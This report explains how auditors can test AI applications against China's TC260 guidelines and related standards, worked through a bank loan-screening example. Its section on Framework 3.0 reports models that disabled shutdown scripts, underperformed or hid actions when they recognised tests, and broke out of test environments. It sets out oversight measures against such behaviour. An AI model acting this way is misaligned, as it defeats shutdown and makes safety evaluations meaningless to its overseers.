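An auditor can't check an AI application using the guidelines alone, because they set principles without thresholds or tests. For example, two auditors using different measures of fairness could disagree about whether a bank's loan-screening application discriminates, and neither could use the guidelines to prove the other wrong.

An auditor can check compliance if the bank first sets its own measurable limit for each recommendation. For example, TC260 recommends emergency intervention, but the published accounts give no time limit. The bank could promise to stop the application within 15 minutes of an alarm, which an auditor can time. The application would make about 100 more decisions in those 15 minutes. A less careful bank could promise to stop it within a day and always pass, so the auditor should also ask why the bank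 chose its limit and what other lenders have chosen.

### Tests for the main recommendations

| Recommendation | Record or test | Sign of compliance on paper only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caution before building | Read every AI proposal from the past two years | The bank has never dropped or changed one |
| Human judgment | Plant files with known errors in the officers' queue | Officers sign everything, and nobody knows how many errors they catch |
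| Supervision | Ask for the last fault that monitoring found and what staff did about it | Reports come out monthly but have never led to a change |
| Emergency intervention | Stop the application at night without warning | Drills take place only in office hours, with notice |
| Correction | Follow 20 upheld complaints through to the engineers | Applicants get an apology, and the same error returns |
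| No discrimination | Recalculate results by group from the raw decisions | The bank chose its measure after seeing the results |
| Traceability | Rebuild a random sample of old decisions | The log has scores but not the version that produced them |
| Right to opt out | Have test applicants ask for a human officer | The option exists but takes three weeks |
| Least data needed | Compare the data the application reads with its stated purposes | The policy lists five items, and the database has 40 |
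| Care for vulnerable groups | Have older and disabled people try to apply | Only the bank's own staff have tried |
| Less environmental harm | Measure electricity use per 1,000 decisions | The annual report mentions efficiency but gives no figure |

Most of these tests trace real cases, because a policy document doesn't show whether people follow the policy. The signs in the last column are reasons to look further, since they may have innocent explanations. For example, a bank may never have dropped a proposal because all of its proposals were good.

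To check traceability, the auditor has to decide how many past decisions to try to reconstruct. If the bank cannot reconstruct 5% of its decisions, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it cannot reconstruct 1%, the auditor needs a sample of 299 for the same chance. Both samples are small for a bank that makes 10,000 decisions a day. The auditor has to draw the sample, because the result means very little if the bank draws it.

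Some of the tests inconvenience customers. For example, stopping the application for 15 minutes at night delays about 100 applicants if requests arrive evenly. This is a reason to hold such drills only once or twice a year, but not to replace them with a discussion.

### What the January draft adds

TC260's draft general guide of January 2026 supplies much of the procedure that the guidelines lack. It divides an application's life into seven stages, from planning to retirement, and sets out what a firm should do at each. During verification, the firm tests the application against the targets it set earlier for reliability, fairness, transparency and explainability. If the application falls slightly short, engineers adjust the model and retest it until it passes. If the application falls far short, they go back to the design stage.

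TC260 doesn't say how large a shortfall counts as slight. Suppose the bank's target is to approve 90% of the applicants who would repay. Missing it by one percentage point probably calls for adjustment, and missing it by 20 for a new design, but the bank has to decide where to draw the line. If engineers repeat the test on the same 5,000 files, the model may improve on those files without improving on new ones, so an auditor should keep a set of files that the engineers have never seen.

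Under the draft, firms repeat the tests every year and whenever monitoring shows a small change in risk. After a serious incident, or a marked change in the application's setting, capability or scale, they first test whether the safety design still works. If it doesn't, they return to planning. An auditor can check this by comparing test dates with the dates of updates and incidents. If the bank's daily requests rose from 10,000 to 50,000 in March and it last tested the application the previous June, it has not followed the draft.

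The advice on retiring applications conflicts with traceability. When a firm withdraws an application, TC260 wants it to dispose of the model, the training data and users' data so that nobody can recover them. A bank that did this at once could no longer reproduce the old model's refusals, so it couldn't properly explain one to an applicant who complained a year later. However, the draft lets firms archive what they need to keep, for a stated period and with restricted access. The bank should use that exception for every version whose decisions an applicant could still challenge.

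The January draft gives an auditor a sequence, a timetable and a list of things to test, but the firm still sets most of the pass marks.

### Grading the loan-screening application

A firm also needs to know how much checking its application deserves. On 15 July 2026, TC260 released a draft recommended standard for classifying and grading the security of AI applications. As China Briefing describes the method, the firm first classifies the application in three dimensions:

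- its setting, such as finance, healthcare or education
- its task, such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something by itself
- its capability and autonomy

The firm then rates each risk by how likely it is and how much harm it would do. The five levels are low, general, relatively serious, major and extraordinarily major, and the highest rating applies to the whole application.

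The setting of the bank's application is finance. Its task is harder to classify, because the application approves clear cases by itself but only advises officers about refusals. The cautious choice is to treat it as deciding alone. Its capability is narrow, since it predicts repayment and uses no tools.

An appendix to the draft lists risks in five domains. China Briefing names the domains but does not give a scoring table, so the levels below are illustrative.

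| Risk domain | What could go wrong at the bank | Likelihood | Harm | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber systems | Thieves copy applicants' financial records | Low | High | 3, relatively serious |
| Information | Refusal letters give the wrong reason | Medium | Low | 2, general |
| Physical world | Almost nothing | Very low | Very low | 1, low |
| Cognition and derivative risks | Officers forget how to judge a file unaided | Medium | Medium | 2, general |
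| Ethics | The application underrates reliable rural applicants for months | Medium | High | 3, relatively serious |

The application as a whole is therefore at level 3. The average would be 2.2, close to "general", but the software's low physical risk doesn't offset a serious risk to applicants. If the bank encrypted its records better, the first risk might fall to level 2, but the ethical risk would keep the overall level at 3. If the bank stopped having officers read the refusals, the ethical risk would arguably rise to level 4, raising the overall level to 4 as well.

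The rule gives an application with one major risk the same grade as an application with five. The bank's board should see all five results, or it won't know where to spend money first.

The July draft treats ethics as a separate domain, so an ethical risk can raise an application's grade even if its cybersecurity is perfect. This is probably the most likely way for the harms in the May guidelines to affect what a firm has to do. China Briefing expects that regulators may later attach stricter filing, assessment or licensing duties to the higher grades.

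#### Matching the firm to the application

In the January draft, TC260 wants every organisation that builds or runs an application to have a security maturity level at least as high as the application's own level. If the bank bought its level 3 application from a small software firm at level 2, the firm would have to reach level 3, or the bank would have to find another supplier.

Neither scale is final. In the January draft, TC260 could cite only unnumbered "relevant national standards" for both. AI Safety in China reports that the committee's 2026 priorities, published in April, included grading and maturity assessment. The draft method for assessing maturity followed on 26 August, in a batch of seven drafts listed by USITO, which represents American technology companies in China.

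Grading also gives firms a reason to understate what their products do. China Briefing advises companies to design an application around a target level, because lowering the grade of a finished product costs far more. This is sensible if the bank adds real safeguards, but the bank could also write "decision support" on the form while its officers approve whatever the software suggests. The planted-error test would expose that, so an auditor should run it before accepting the grade.

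#### The comment deadline

China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert both give 13 September 2027 as the deadline for comments on the July draft. China Briefing interprets the 14-month period as a sign that TC260 expects extensive industry input. The year is more likely a mistake for 2026, which may have started in TC260's own notice. 13 September 2026 was exactly 60 days after publication, the same period TC260 allowed for its August batch. If 2026 is correct, the consultation has already closed. A company that still wants to comment should confirm the deadline with the committee rather than rely on either tracker.

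### An industry standard for managing AI risks

Auditors who don't want to wait for TC260 can use a standard from the industry ministry. In July 2026, the ministry approved *人工智能 安全治理 系统风险管理能力要求* (YD/T 7173-2026), which covers managing the risks of AI systems. The standard takes effect on 1 November and is voluntary, as the "T" in its number indicates. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) wrote it with 22 universities, institutes and companies. In *推动AI强化安全治理能力*, an article for the business news outlet Yicai, Song (2026) reports that the standard contains a checklist of risks, a table of assessment methods, and forms for reporting risks and the response to them.

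The checklist turns a broad principle into items an auditor can check. For the security of application services, it lists three sources of risk: not telling people what a model can and can't do, letting unlabelled false content spread widely, and processing personal data without consent. It also lists the controls a firm should have for each. Firms also have to arrange independent verification of how a system runs and what it produces.

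This standard has four grades of risk and the July draft has five, so a firm that uses both must keep two sets of grades. The grades also depend on whose loss the firm counts. In Song's examples, a small financial loss or slight damage to an organisation's reputation is a low risk, and a halt to its key business is a severe one. Wrongly refusing a loan costs the bank almost nothing, so a bank that counted only its own losses would give that mistake the lowest grade, even though a family could lose its shop as a result. An auditor should therefore ask for a separate grade for harm to applicants.

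TC260 is preparing more specific documents. According to *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026), on the news portal Sina, TC260's AI working group met in Shanghai on 18 July and voted on moving six sector documents towards public comment. They cover finance, education, health, broadcasting, emergency management and government services. The group also discussed a mandatory national standard with basic security requirements for AI agents. If TC260 finishes that standard, a bank that turns its application into an agent will face at least some mandatory tests.

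### AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

TC260's most detailed text on losing control of AI is its AI Safety Governance Framework, not the guidelines. Version 1.0 dates from 9 September 2024 (SESEC, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, 2024). Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025, and *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) called it a significant upgrade. Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026.

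Wen Yuheng, an associate professor of AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, explained how the framework's versions differ in an interview in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). By his account, version 1.0 dealt with risks in the technology and its use. Version 2.0 added wider effects, including those on employment and ethics, and a set of principles for trustworthy AI. Version 3.0 pays more attention to agents and robots. This account is slightly oversimplified, because version 1.0 already covered ethics.

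In the preface to version 3.0 of the framework, TC260 names the two earlier versions as its basis and does not mention the May guidelines. The framework and the guidelines both put people first, call for agile governance and give separate responsibilities to developers, service providers and users, but these ideas are so common in Chinese AI policy that the overlap doesn't show borrowing. The two documents also had partly different drafters. Xinhua names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the internet regulator's data centre among the framework's drafters, but not CESI or Tsinghua University.

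#### What it adds on loss of control

The published wording of the May guidelines describes people losing control mainly by giving it up. The housing officials who approve an AI ranking without reading it, for example, could regain control by reading the rankings before they approve them. Framework 3.0 also covers systems that stop people from taking control back.

The framework cites industry reports of models that changed or disabled a shutdown script to keep working after being ordered to shut down. Other models recognised that they were in a test and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Some broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 warns that such behaviour could defeat safety limits and human intervention, and casts doubt on safety evaluations.

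In the preface, TC260 describes AI as beginning to improve itself at an accelerating pace and asks whether people will still be able to foresee and control its direction. It calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, and for shared international rules on catastrophic risks. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that researchers at the American developer Anthropic have warned about.

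This matters little for the bank's present application, which only predicts repayment. But if the bank replaced it with an agent that could pay out loans, two of the tests in the audit table would become less reliable. An agent that behaved well in an announced drill might behave differently at other times, so the auditor should compare its behavior in tests with the logs of its real work. The stop control should also not depend on the agent's cooperation. The bank can cut off the agent's access to the payment system from outside instead of instructing it to stop.

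Framework 3.0 also explains why it is difficult to audit a model from an outside supplier. If the model is closed, its maker designs the safeguards and outsiders can hardly verify them. If it is open, anyone who runs it can weaken or remove the safeguards, and the maker can't repair every copy. A bank that buys a closed model should therefore make sure the contract lets it test the model. If the bank uses an open model, the auditor should test the copy the bank runs, since the maker's published results may come from a different one.

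#### Grading, agents and trustworthy AI

Three appendices cover risk grading, the management of risks from agents, and basic principles for trustworthy AI. The agent appendix is the longest. According to Wen, the principles for trustworthy AI date back to version 2.0.

The framework grades risk by setting, level of intelligence and scale of use, whereas the July draft uses type of task instead of scale. If the bank's volume rose fivefold, its scale of use would change under the framework, but the July draft could count the extra volume only as greater likelihood or harm.

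The framework is voluntary, but Wen calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow when managing the risks of AI products, so auditors have reason to know it.

#### Who would do the testing

In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described three layers of checking: companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators re-examine a selection. Each layer can correct a weakness in the one before. A company knows its own systems best but wants to pass. An outside tester is more independent, but the company pays for the test and can choose a lenient tester. Regulators have no stake in the result, but they can visit only a few companies.

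The testing is incomplete. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the internet regulator's data centre, said in the same report that China urgently needs regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. His centre helped draft both Framework 3.0 and the January guide, so he has little reason to exaggerate the gap.

### Evidence that companies use the guidelines

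The clearest company statement from the launch was about Alibaba's ethics committee for large language models. Zhou Jingren told Jiang and Shi that the company had invited experts from different fields to work on the problems. But Alibaba set up the committee when it began working on such models, so it can't be a response to guidelines published in May 2026. In the published remarks, Zhou didn't say how many products the committee had changed or stopped, which an auditor would want to know first.

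As Alibaba's case illustrates, a large company can comply fully without having changed anything if SESEC is right that the guidelines summarise what mainstream firms already do. The best evidence of the guidelines' effect would come from smaller firms that altered a product after May and recorded why.

Tenders could also provide evidence if buyers required bidders to meet TC260-005 and rejected those who didn't. China Briefing has made a forecast about tenders, but it concerns the July grading standard.

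In June 2026, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center issued a guide for companies applying for a level-one qualification in AI security services. The certificate shows that a firm is qualified to provide these services. It doesn't show that its customers' applications follow the ethics-safety guidelines, so a bank couldn't claim that its application follows them just because it hired a certified firm.

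CAICT has published test results for related risks. It runs a safety benchmark for AI models, which it expanded in February 2026 to cover agents, deception and loss of control. Its first results for the year were for agents that run on people's own devices. According to AI Safety in China, these agents seldom produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. CAICT has usually not named the products it tested. This probably makes companies more willing to take part, but it prevents a bank from using the results to choose between two suppliers.

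### Hong Kong's checks of 60 organisations

On 19 May 2026, the day TC260 released its guidelines, Hong Kong's Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data published findings from a check of 60 organisations. Li reports that 57 of them (95%) used AI in their daily work, for tasks including customer service, risk management and recruitment.

All the organisations reviewed had written statements about collecting personal information, set periods for keeping it, and took suitable security measures when handling it through AI systems. Most kept a person involved in monitoring their systems and carried out regular internal audits or independent assessments. The regulator followed up with recommendations for developing and using AI.

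This is good news about privacy in Hong Kong, but it is weak evidence that organisations follow TC260's guidelines. Hong Kong has its own privacy law, and the regulator checked how organisations handled personal data. An organisation could pass and still offer no way to refuse AI, ignore its electricity use or encourage customers to depend on a chatbot.

The regulator found no privacy failures among 60 organisations. Even if it had picked them at random, up to about 5% of all organisations could still be failing on privacy, by the same arithmetic as the auditor's sample of 59. Li doesn't say how the regulator chose the 60. If it favoured large or well-known organisations, the failure rate among the others could be much higher.

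The findings also concern procedures more than outcomes. An organisation can set a period for keeping data and then forget to delete the data, so a stronger check would take 50 records that should have been deleted and search for them in the database and its backups. "Most" is also vague and could mean 31 organisations or 59. Li's account also does not include how often the people monitoring the systems catch a mistake.
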